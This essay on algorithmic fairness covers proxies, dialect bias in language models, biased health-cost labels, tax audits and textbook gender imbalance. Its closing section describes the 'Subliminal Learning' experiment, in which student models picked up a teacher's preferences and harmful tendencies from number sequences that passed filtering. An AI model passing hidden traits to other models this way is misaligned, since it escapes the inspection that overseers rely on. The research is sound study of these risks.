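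The payroll records already match the world, so any change makes them less accurate. An economist studying the pay gap needs the figure of 45,000 to stay as it is, but a company making offers should not base them on that figure and has to decide what to pay instead. A census cannot supply that amount, or determine how many of the pictures under "CEO" should show women. Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the 2017 study of embeddings, proposed in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that developers treat biases as part of language and establish explicitly which are acceptable, rather than try to sanitise language.

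Some scholars want systems to depart deliberately from the historical record. Charley Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, describes a 2021 proposal by Davis, Williams and Yang for "algorithmic reparation". Applied to Amazon's hiring model, it would make gender a main variable and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants to counteract the conditions that had kept them out. This addresses historical bias directly, but someone still has to choose the size of the adjustment.

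Deliberately departing from real demographics can also make a system's output less accurate. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) cites Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Users who wanted a picture of that army needed historical accuracy, and the more diverse result misinformed them.

### Two assumptions about a recorded gap

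Age is unusually easy to check. Ability, diligence and the risk of committing a crime are harder, because nobody has a list of true values to compare the records with. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the *construct space*, the qualities on which an institution would like to base a decision, from the *observed space*, the recorded features that stand in for them. A college may want to know an applicant's potential, but it has only grades and test scores. To infer potential from these, it has to assume something about how they are related.

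They describe two common assumptions. *What you see is what you get* holds that the records show people nearly as they are. If two applicants are a distance *d* apart in true ability and *d′* apart on paper, then |*d* − *d′*| ≤ ε for every pair, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. *We're all equal* holds that the distribution of true ability is almost the same in every group, so that shifting people's abilities by less than ε on average would turn one group's distribution into another's. Any larger gap between groups in the records must then come from the way institutions measure people.

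The assumption determines which procedure is fair. If the records show people as they are, the college should treat applicants with similar records similarly. Equalising the groups' admission rates would then reject stronger applicants from one group and admit weaker ones from another. If the groups are actually alike and the records distort this, the college should give them similar outcomes, because treating similar records similarly would reproduce the distortion in its decisions. Friedler and colleagues prove versions of these results and conclude that no procedure is right under both assumptions.

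*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two assumptions contradict each other once the records contain a gap between groups. Both can also be false, since a real difference and a distortion can occur together. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a hypothetical example in which police are much more likely to arrest members of one group than of another for the same crime. Arrest records would then overstate how often the first group reoffends, but proving this requires the true rates, which are usually impossible to measure.

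### One table of scores, two explanations

The records are not enough to resolve the question, as a hypothetical example shows. Two groups of 100 pupils take a mathematics test. Group A averages 70 points and group B averages 60.

One explanation is unequal coaching. Both groups are equally good at mathematics, but families in group A pay for lessons in test technique, which add 10 points to their children's scores and teach no mathematics. The other explanation is unequal schooling. In that case, nobody received coaching, the test is accurate, and group B's schools taught their pupils less mathematics.

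| Recorded score | Pupils in A | Pupils in B | True skill under unequal coaching | True skill under unequal schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 0 | A: 70 | 80 |
| 70 | 40 | 30 | A: 60, B: 70 | 70 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | A: 50, B: 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | B: 50 | 50 |

The auditor sees only the first three columns, which are the same under both explanations. Testing a million more pupils would give the same proportions. The scores contain no typing errors, and the sample leaves nobody out.

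Suppose a college admits everyone with at least 70 points, which means 70 pupils from group A and 30 from group B. Under unequal coaching, this is unfair because it admits 40 pupils from A whose true skill is 60 and rejects 40 from B with the same skill. Subtracting 10 points from everyone in A corrects the error, and the college then takes 30 pupils from each group. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) explains that such adjustments rest on the assumption that a given score is harder for one group to reach.

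Under unequal schooling, the same subtraction would introduce an error. The college would reject 40 pupils from A with a skill of 70 while admitting 30 from B with the same skill. Group B's pupils have still suffered an injustice, but it happened in the classroom, and the test accurately measured its effect on their skill. Better teaching would repair it, and extra lessons after admission might too.

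### Two causal stories with identical data

In the test example, the missing fact is true skill. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show that the ambiguity can remain even when the recorded outcome is correct, by constructing two causal scenarios that produce identical data.

A hypothetical lender has two equally large groups of borrowers, *A* = 1 and *A* = −1. The outcome *Y* is 1 if a borrower repays and −1 if not.

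In one scenario, group membership affects repayment (*Y*) in a way the lender does not record, and 88% of the first group repay but only 12% of the second. The lender knows each borrower's financial record *X*₂, which equals *Y* plus random noise and is related to the group only through repayment. It also knows *X*₁, a feature such as the language spoken at home, which here matches the group perfectly. The most accurate score, *R* = *X*₁ + *X*₂, adds a point for belonging to one group and subtracts one for belonging to the other, which looks like profiling.

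In the other story, the groups differ in wealth, *X*₃, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *X*₃ = *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*))

The most accurate score is simply *R* = *X*₃. A lender who uses it makes no direct use of anyone's group.

Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth so that each combination of group, outcome and score is as common in one story as in the other. Two borrowers, one from each group, who both score 0.5 each have a 73% chance of repaying. If the lender is profiling, the borrower from the first group has a financial record of −0.5 and the other has one of 1.5, and the adjustment for group cancels the difference. If the lender is scoring wealth, the two borrowers are equally wealthy.

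Any test that uses only group, score and outcome therefore cannot distinguish profiling from scoring by wealth. Adding the features does not help, because a dataset with all three columns would show only that *X*₃ = *X*₁ + *X*₂, which is consistent with both explanations. Hardt and colleagues conclude that learning more requires interpreting the features or making causal assumptions about them.

This constructed case proves that such ambiguity is possible, but not that every real dataset is equally ambiguous. A real lender would also know, from how the data was collected, which column holds language and which holds wealth.

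### What outside evidence can settle

To find out whether unequal coaching or unequal schooling explains the gap, researchers could give a random sample of both groups an unfamiliar test that nobody had prepared for. Both groups should average 60 if coaching explains the gap, while group A should average 70 and group B 60 if schooling does. Averages of 65 and 60 would suggest that each explains half of the gap. Researchers could also offer the coaching to randomly chosen pupils in group B and see whether it raises their skill or only their scores.

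Friedler and colleagues cite research that found that verbal questions on the SAT, the American college admissions test, work differently for African American test-takers. This casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. Guilbeault and colleagues could call the age gap in Google's pictures a distortion because they had census figures and dates of birth.

Census comparisons, new tests and trials all add information that was not in the audited dataset. Comparing a sample with the census is ordinary data governance, but setting a new test or running a trial means collecting evidence about how the records came about. Broad governance can require a college to record its assumption that scores reflect skill, which others can then test. New measurements also rest on assumptions, such as that the unfamiliar test measures both groups equally well.

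Knowing what caused the gap may not settle whom to admit. Suppose the trial proves that unequal schooling explains the whole gap. Following the economist John Roemer, Friedler and colleagues say the remaining disagreement is about when in a person's life society should level the playing field. A college that selects for achievement at the time of application can keep its threshold of 70 points and admit 70 pupils from group A and 30 from group B. A college that wants to offset differences in schooling will admit about equal numbers from each group, although it has the same scores and accepts the same explanation for them.

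## Proxies in features and in recorded outcomes

In Hardt, Price and Srebro's lending example, the language spoken at home matches a borrower's group perfectly. Deleting the group column would not remove the information about group, because the language feature acts as a proxy for it. A label can also be a proxy, when an institution records one outcome but cares about another. Both kinds of column may contain accurate and inoffensive records, so an auditor looking for errors or insults will find nothing wrong.

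### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

"Fairness through unawareness" is the idea that a model cannot discriminate by sex or race if developers remove that column before training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls this naive because other features encode the attribute indirectly. Many weak clues together are enough to reveal it, so no single feature has to match it as closely as language does in the lender's case.

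Suppose there are two equally large groups, A and B, and a list of yes-or-no features, such as owning a car or playing a team sport. Each feature is present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Within each group the features are independent, so knowing one says nothing about the others. Someone who sees a single feature and guesses "A" whenever it is present will be right 60% of the time. Someone who sees an odd number *n* of features should guess "A" when more than half are present, and will be right with probability

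accuracy(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *n*.

| Number of features | Average number present in A | Average number present in B | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 65% |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | about 85% |
| 101 | 60.6 | 40.4 | about 98% |

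Accuracy rises because the distance between the two averages grows in proportion to *n*, while the standard deviation of individuals around each average grows only with the square root of *n*. Going from 25 features to 101 increases the distance from 5 to about 20, but the standard deviation only from about 2.4 to 4.9.

Real features overlap, so adding more of them improves a model's ability to identify the group more slowly. Twenty-five copies of the same feature would still identify the group only 60% of the time. But a company that feeds every word of a covering letter into its model has thousands of features, which don't all carry the same information.

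A model can use such clues without explicitly guessing anyone's sex. In the example of the accountants whose employers pay men 50,000 and equally experienced women 45,000, suppose the company deletes the column for sex but keeps 25 features of the kind just described, each present in 60% of men and 40% of women and otherwise irrelevant to pay. If there are as many men as women, each present feature multiplies the odds that the accountant is a man by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each absent one divides them by 1.5. For an accountant with 15 of the 25 features, the odds of being a man are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. The pay prediction that minimizes average squared error is then about 49,400. For an accountant with 10 of the features, it is about 45,600.

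Deleting the attribute reduced the gap between a typical man and a typical woman from 5,000 to about 3,800. With 101 features, the gap would return to almost the full 5,000. Deletion can therefore help when the remaining features reveal little about the attribute, but the benefit shrinks as the dataset gains features. The company could delete the proxies too. This would lose little useful information if they are irrelevant to the job, but a feature such as years of experience may reveal an applicant's sex and also matter for the work.

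A model can produce equal average results across groups and still use these clues. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a model that favours a group through one feature and penalises it through another, so the two effects cancel. The thesis proposes an "Equal Treatment Inspector" to detect this. An auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision and trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from these contributions. If the second model beats chance, the original model treats the groups differently. The test requires people's protected attributes, so a company that has deleted them from all its records cannot run it.

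### Race and insurance in medical images

An auditor can read the column headings in a table of features and guess which ones reveal race, but a medical image has only pixels. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary image models could tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists had widely believed nobody could do.

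The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also worked on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.

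Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Limiting the data to a single hospital or a single type of equipment made little difference. Dimming the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density also had little effect, leaving an AUC of 0.96 for black patients. Models usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with all of it, so the signal was not confined to one part of the picture.

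The 2021 draft of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race*, reports a result that matters more for deletion. The researchers trained a model only to detect disease. They froze it, removed its last layer and trained a new last layer to predict race from what the model had extracted from each image. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86 for black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. The disease model had picked up information about race although nobody had given it race as a feature or trained it to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues doubt that developers can make such models "colorblind", because removing the signal would require degrading the images until a radiologist could no longer use them for diagnosis.

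Other researchers have found weaker signals of race. Gichoya and colleagues mention an earlier study of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays that reached an AUC of only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could read age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately and did poorly at other institutions. There, the models seemed to infer race from known differences between the patient groups. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the signal to how hospitals take the pictures. If so, better control of the imaging could remove some of that signal.

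A chest X-ray can also contain information about a patient's economic status. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of image model to distinguish patients with private insurance from patients on Medicaid (the American public programme for people with low incomes) or Medicare (the programme for older or disabled people). They excluded everyone aged 65 or over, because most Americans of that age have public insurance whatever their income. They also excluded every image that showed an abnormality or a medical device. This left 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford.

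| Information the model received | What it predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray image | Race | 0.91–0.99 |
| Age, sex, disease and build | Race | 0.65 |
| Normal chest X-ray, Boston | Public or private insurance | 0.70 |
| Normal chest X-ray, Stanford | Public or private insurance | 0.68 |
| Age, sex and race | Public or private insurance | 0.59 |
| Chest X-ray with randomly shuffled insurance labels | Public or private insurance | 0.51 |

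The insurance figures come from the best model in each test. With an AUC of 0.70, a model would rank a randomly chosen pair of patients, one from each group, in the wrong order three times in ten. This signal is far weaker than the one for race, but age, sex and race, as the researchers recorded them, could not fully explain it. When the researchers trained and tested on white patients only, the AUC in the Boston data fell only from 0.701 to 0.695.

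The source of the signal is unclear. Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that poverty, stress and nutrition may leave faint traces in the body, but they could not rule out differences in positioning, exposure or calibration. The comparison with age is also rough, because they sorted patients into only three age bands and an image may reveal age more precisely.

Neither study shows that a diagnostic model *uses* what it can detect. But an MIT team found that imaging models seem to use race, sex and age as shortcuts to a diagnosis, as Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The evidence is weaker for insurance. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared the performance of 117 models across insurance groups within the same hospitals. The AUC differed significantly between the groups in 59 models, but in none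 once the researchers compared only patients in the same age band.

That result suggests that age accounts for much of the gap, although the test had also become less sensitive and may have missed some real differences. The median difference in false positive rates fell from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference that chance alone would produce rose from 0.020 to 0.054.

An auditor can learn little from looking at the images in either case. Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model misclassified all black patients because of their race, radiologists with the same images could not tell. An auditor can find the proxy only by training a model to detect it, which requires knowing the patients' race or insurance.

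### Dialect as a proxy for race

Written language can reveal race without mentioning it. Speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own regular grammar, may say "I be so happy" where speakers of standard American English say "I am so happy". *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models judge people by such differences.

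They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers they know only from recordings. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations, and put each into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be". They measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm about 0.69. An average logarithm above zero across many texts means the model associates the word more with the dialect. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

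The researchers examined 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models associated most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white American students had chosen to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the answers were much more positive. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives for the named group and only negative ones for the dialect.

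The models also matched speakers of African American English less often with jobs such as professor or psychologist and more often with cook, soldier or guard. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures show that dialect affects the models' judgements, but they do not measure how large the effect would be in a real trial with other evidence.

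Hofmann and colleagues tested scrambled text and Appalachian English, and found that a general bias against unusual spelling or regional dialects did not explain the results. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained further on people's judgements of its answers. They rated the adjectives each model produced on a scale from −2 (least favourable) to 2 (most favourable). The average rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when prompts named African Americans explicitly. When prompts used African American English instead, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues think developers filter and correct the racism they know about, but don't include training examples that teach models to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

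Later models still make such judgements. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts with the same content in both dialects. All 19 rated the dialect version as less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and its writer as less hireable, by about 30 points. A recruiter might defend the judgement about professionalism as a remark about register, since few people write formal letters in any dialect, but the judgement about hireability is harder to defend when the content is the same.

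Törnberg also varied the names in otherwise identical biographies. All 19 models rated people with typically black names as *more* hireable than people with typically white names, by 3 points on average. He suggests that developers have corrected the form of discrimination that auditors test most often. A company that tested its hiring model by swapping names would conclude that the model did not disadvantage black applicants, and might never test dialect.

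Two smaller studies had similar results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets from the same collection that Hofmann and colleagues used. The gaps between ratings of the dialect and standard versions generally grew when a model was given both together, which is closer to how an employer compares candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger. Further training on pairs with equal scores narrowed the gap for half of the traits and widened it for others. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, used only 15 pairs of sentences. Asked to choose between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 dialect sentences and 8 of the standard ones,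 while two other models showed weaker differences or none. The newest models in these studies came out in 2025, so the results may not hold for models released in late 2026.

### When deletion makes outcomes worse

Deleting a protected attribute can harm a group when the same feature value indicates different risks for different groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men get the same reading on a blood test, and 20 of the women and 10 of the men have a certain disease. A model that uses each patient's sex estimates the risk at 20% for the women and 10% for the men. A model without that column estimates 15% for everybody. If the hospital offers a scan to patients with an estimated risk of at least 18%, deleting the column means that none of the women get one, including the 20 who are ill.

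Deleting the group column also prevents a correction for unequal measurement. In the mathematics test example, a college can subtract the 10 points that coaching added only if it knows who belongs to group A. Without that column, it has to treat a coached 70 and an uncoached 70 as equal.

With the accountants' salaries, by contrast, a model with access to sex reproduces the whole pay gap, and deleting sex at least narrows the gap. In both the payroll and blood test examples, the data show only that sex improves the prediction. To decide whether to delete sex as a feature, the developer has to know whether it predicts a real difference in need or an injustice in the label.

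Something like deletion can occur inside a language model. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model's answers acceptable to people. Alignment cut agreement with openly racist statements to almost 0%, but stereotyped answers on tests of indirect association rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that the aligned models often did not represent race internally in these tests. They think that representing race normally activates a model's safeguards, so the safeguards stay off when race is not represented.

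### Health costs in place of health needs

Even a model with no proxies among its features can be unfair if its label measures the wrong thing. A well-known example is a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as more appointments and dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, 2019), using the records of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital.

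The tool's developers wanted to predict which patients would need the most care. Insurers' databases don't record need directly, so the developers trained the model to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Cost is a sensible first choice because ill people generally cost more than healthy ones, insurers record every payment, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The model's features did not include race.

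However, black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average than white patients at the same level of health. Some had more difficulty getting to a doctor or taking time off work, and some doctors may have treated them differently. To see how this affects the scores, suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on white patients and $1,600 on black patients, and offers the programme to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000.

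| Patient | Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost | Offered extra care |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | $8,000 | Yes |
| Black | 4 | $6,400 | No |
| Black | 5 | $8,000 | Yes |

Every prediction in the table is exactly right, but a black patient has to be sicker than a white one to qualify. The real tool passed ordinary checks because these compare a model's predictions with the label, and black and white patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health. Among patients at the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white ones. *AI 'sees' race in X-rays. But how?* reports that the tool assigned black people lower risk scores and referred them less often to the programme.

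The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and features but with different labels. When the model predicted total cost, black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the highest 3% of scores. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, they made up 26.7%. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among black patients at a given score by 84% in a national dataset.

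Collecting more records would not have achieved this, because even a sample with equal numbers of black and white patients would have contained the same $1,800 difference. Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The new label could therefore still understate the needs of people with poor access to care, though less than the old one did.

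### Tax audits without a column for race

Two labels can also both be accurate and still lead to very different results. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, and found that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

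Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers that can exceed the tax they owe. Black taxpayers claim this credit more often, but that was not the main reason for the difference. Even among claimants, the IRS audited black taxpayers far more often.

To find out why, the researchers used IRS audits of randomly chosen returns. These audits measure how much tax people underpay without the distortion found in ordinary audit records. Ordinary records reflect earlier decisions about whom to audit, just as arrest records reflect where police patrol. The researchers then simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit among people who claimed the credit.

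The result depended on what the rule maximised. Suppose one return has an 80% chance of containing a $1,000 error, and another has a 30% chance of containing a $10,000 error. An agency that wants to minimise fruitless audits will choose the first, while one that wants to recover the most tax will choose the second, because its expected error is larger (0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000, compared with 0.8 × $1,000 = $800). In the simulations, a rule that maximised the underpaid tax it detected did not audit black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. Black taxpayers' audit rate tended to rise under rules that minimised fruitless audits, rules that looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, and rules that limited the number of complicated returns, such as those with business income, which take more staff time to audit.

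In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial research supported the finding that it audited black taxpayers at higher rates. In September he announced that the agency would substantially reduce audits by post that focus on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits, and would test changes to how it selects these returns. The changes were for the next round of audits, so the announcement could not include evidence that they had narrowed the gap in audit rates.

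### Data defect or design choice

The costs that the health tool used as its label were correct, and an accountant could have used them to plan next year's budget. They were defective only for ranking patients by need. That points to a design choice, as does the fact that the diagnoses needed for a better label were already in the patients' records. Suresh and Guttag would call the label a measurement problem, though that term makes it sound like a defect in the data.

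This dispute is partly about words, but it affects who has to look for the problem. If an organisation treats a bad label as a data defect and practises data governance in the narrow sense, its data team will check that the costs are complete and correctly copied, a check the health tool would have passed. If the organisation treats the label as a design choice, the people who commissioned the tool have to defend cost as a measure of need, and somebody may ask whether the same illness costs the same for every group.

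Data governance in the broad sense covers that question. Reviewers could have caught the problem before anyone used the tool, but writing down "cost stands for need" would not have been enough. They would have had to compare cost with another measure of health in each racial group, which required data on patients' race that the tool itself did not use.

The tax audits fit less well, even under the broad sense of data governance. Whether a return contains an error and how much tax is missing are both facts about the return, and a review of the data can establish what each one measures. But the review can't determine whether the IRS should prefer a high rate of successful audits or a large amount of recovered tax. The limit on audits of complicated returns has even less to do with the data, because it depends on how many trained auditors the agency has and what else it wants them to do.

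## Text that passes inspection and still carries a pattern

Filters for offensive language usually check one sentence or document at a time. That works for slurs, which a filter can recognise wherever they appear. Other biases show up only in word counts across a whole collection, and some patterns in training data are invisible to every reader. These cases test the premise that inspecting the data reveals what is wrong with it.

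### What a careful reader can find

*Disagreeable, Slovenly, Honest and Un-named Women* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) classifies gender bias in school texts and in WordNet, a dictionary database that developers often use in language software. WordNet defines a policeman as a member of a police force, so a male word covers a job that either sex can do. It defines a horseman as a man skilled in riding, but a horsewoman only as "a woman horseman". An editor can spot such entries by reading them, and software can flag many by searching for endings such as "-man".

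Some sentences are harder to judge, such as "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company." This is biased if fathers work there too, because it assumes that mothers are responsible for the children, but it is accurate if the only parents at the company are women. A reader can't tell which is true from the sentence alone.

Two of the categories occur only across multiple sentences. In their textbook data, Zhu and colleagues found 32,884 references to male people and 14,308 to female people. About 73% of the male references used a name, compared with 32% of the female ones, which more often used a word such as "mother". There is nothing wrong with any one sentence that mentions somebody's mother without naming her, but multiplying these figures gives roughly 24,200 named references to males and 4,600 to females, a ratio of more than five to one.

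### Counting people in textbooks

For *Sexist textbooks* (2024), Crawfurd and colleagues visited the website of every education ministry in the world and downloaded learning materials in English. With additions from other sites, they collected 1,255 books from 34 countries, containing 37.2 million words. They then counted how often the books used 68 male words, such as "he" and "man", and 68 female ones.

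Male words occurred 178,142 times and female words 82,113 times, so 32% of the gendered words were female. Female words were less common than male words in 28 of the 34 countries. The count left out personal names because only 70% of what the software identified as names were names. Including names raised the female share to 36%.

Crawfurd and colleagues also used software that analyses grammar to find which adjectives and verbs went with each sex. In a 2020 study that Stanford University summarised, Lucy, Demszky and colleagues used similar methods on American history textbooks from Texas schools.

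| Textbooks | Group | Words that went with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 34 countries | Women and girls | married, beautiful, quiet, bake, cook |
| 34 countries | Men and boys | powerful, rich, wise, rule, order |
| Texas history | Women | marry, help, wife, mother, home |
| Texas history | Black people | slave, escaped, owned, barred |
| Texas history | White men | leader, authority, achievement, powerful |

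A filter that looked for hostility towards women would find little in the international collection. On average, the words describing female characters were slightly more positive than those describing male characters (by 0.07 standard deviations), while the words for male characters were slightly more active and dominant. Women were the subject of a sentence, rather than its object, as often as men were.

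The difference was clearer in people's occupations. Of the 20 occupations the books mentioned most, only nurse and domestic help appeared more often with female words than with male words. This measure is rough, since it counts "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor.

The Texas researchers counted the people the books named. Of the 50 named most often, 45 were white men. Eleanor Roosevelt was the only woman, and the four people of colour were Barack Obama, Martin Luther King, Dred Scott and Frederick Douglass. Hispanic students made up 52% of enrolments in Texas schools, but less than 0.25% of the people named were Hispanic.

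### How harmless sentences add up

A reader who opens one of these books at random is unlikely to notice the imbalance. A page might contain ten gendered words, three of them female. Even in a balanced book, where each gendered word is independently and equally likely to be male or female, about 17% of pages with ten gendered words would have three or fewer female ones. In a sample of 1,000 gendered words, however, the chance of fewer than 450 being female is below one in a thousand, so a count of 320 could hardly be an accident. Real gendered words cluster, because a story about one girl repeats "she" many times, so an auditor would need a larger sample than this calculation suggests.

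Language models work through far more text than any auditor, and their training rewards them for learning such frequencies. During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word and receives a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the actual next word rises. Suppose 100 sentences begin "The engineer checked the bridge, and then", and that 90 continue with "he" and 10 with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of *p* and "she" the rest, its average penalty is

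−0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*).

A model that treats both words as equally likely has a penalty of 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when *p* is 0.9. Training therefore moves the model away from equal probabilities and towards the proportions in the text, even though all 100 sentences may be true and none is offensive. Deleting one of the "he" sentences would only lower the best value of *p* from 0.900 to 0.899, so no single sentence accounts for the skew.

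The same process applies to roles and descriptions. If "powerful" occurs mostly near words for men, a model predicts the text better by expecting it there. Leaving a group out of the text causes a different problem, because the model then has few examples from which to learn about its members.

### How much of the imbalance history explains

Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. Every American president had been a man when these books were written, so an accurate chapter on the presidency will name mostly men. According to Stanford University's summary, many textbooks concentrate on formal politics and political leaders rather than on people's lives. Enrolment figures are also a poor guide to how many Hispanic people a history book should name, because they describe today's pupils rather than the people who took part in past events. The researchers did not say what the right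 proportions would be.

But people choose which parts of history to teach. Textbooks in counties where Democrats dominated paid somewhat more attention to women than those in Republican counties, though both covered the same country's history. The researchers also said that the strong association between Black people and words such as "owned" conflicts with recent scholarship on how Black people fought for their freedom. A book can state the facts of slavery correctly and still leave out most of that resistance.

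History is an even weaker explanation for mathematics books, whose word problems usually feature invented people. Crawfurd and colleagues found less than equal female representation in these books too. Home economics had the highest share of female words of any subject.

Textbooks partly reflect the societies that produce them. In countries that scored one standard deviation higher on indexes of women's legal and social position, the share of female words in textbooks was 5 to 6 percentage points higher, after adjustment for income and type of book. This correlation cannot show whether unequal societies produce unequal books or the reverse. The sample also included only books available online, which may differ from those that children in each country use.

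### Models trained on textbook-like text

Developers have sought out text of this kind because it is clear and informative. Microsoft trained its Phi series of small language models largely on text that resembled textbooks, and other developers filter web pages for educational value. Such text contains few insults, so a model trained on it should produce fewer of them. But there is no reason to expect that selecting clear explanations would change how often women appear as leaders.

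Crawfurd and colleagues measured what one kind of model learns from textbooks. They trained a word embedding only on their textbook collection, then retrained it 50 times on random resamples of the sentences to estimate the uncertainty. The words closest to male words, relative to female ones, were "leader", "authority" and "powerful". The words at the female end were "wedding", "slim" and "cousins". Every word about appearance or the home was closer to female words, and almost every word about work or achievement was closer to male ones.

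This evidence comes from a simple model that neither writes text nor judges job applicants. A language model would probably pick up similar associations from the same books, since it also learns which words occur together. How strongly they would affect its answers depends on the rest of its training data and how its developers train it afterwards. Textbooks could make a model less biased if they replaced web pages that contain worse stereotypes. To find out, a developer could train two identical models, one on textbook-like text and one on the same amount of ordinary web text, and compare how they rate job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

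### Number sequences that carry a preference

The patterns in textbooks are at least visible to anybody who counts the right words. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described a pattern that they could not find in the data at all. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took a language model and instructed it to love owls. This version was the *teacher*.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, which produced answers such as "285, 574, 384".
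3. They deleted every answer that did not match a strict format for numbers.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on the remaining numbers. This copy was the *student*.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models, when asked questions such as what their favourite animal was, named their teacher's favourite over 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time. The researchers call it subliminal learning when a model acquires another model's trait from outputs that don't mention that trait.

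They then read many of the sequences themselves and asked language models to classify them, to check whether their filter had missed a hint, but neither approach reliably revealed the trait. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked through math problems. In another experiment, the teacher had a general tendency to give harmful answers. Its students picked up this tendency from numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

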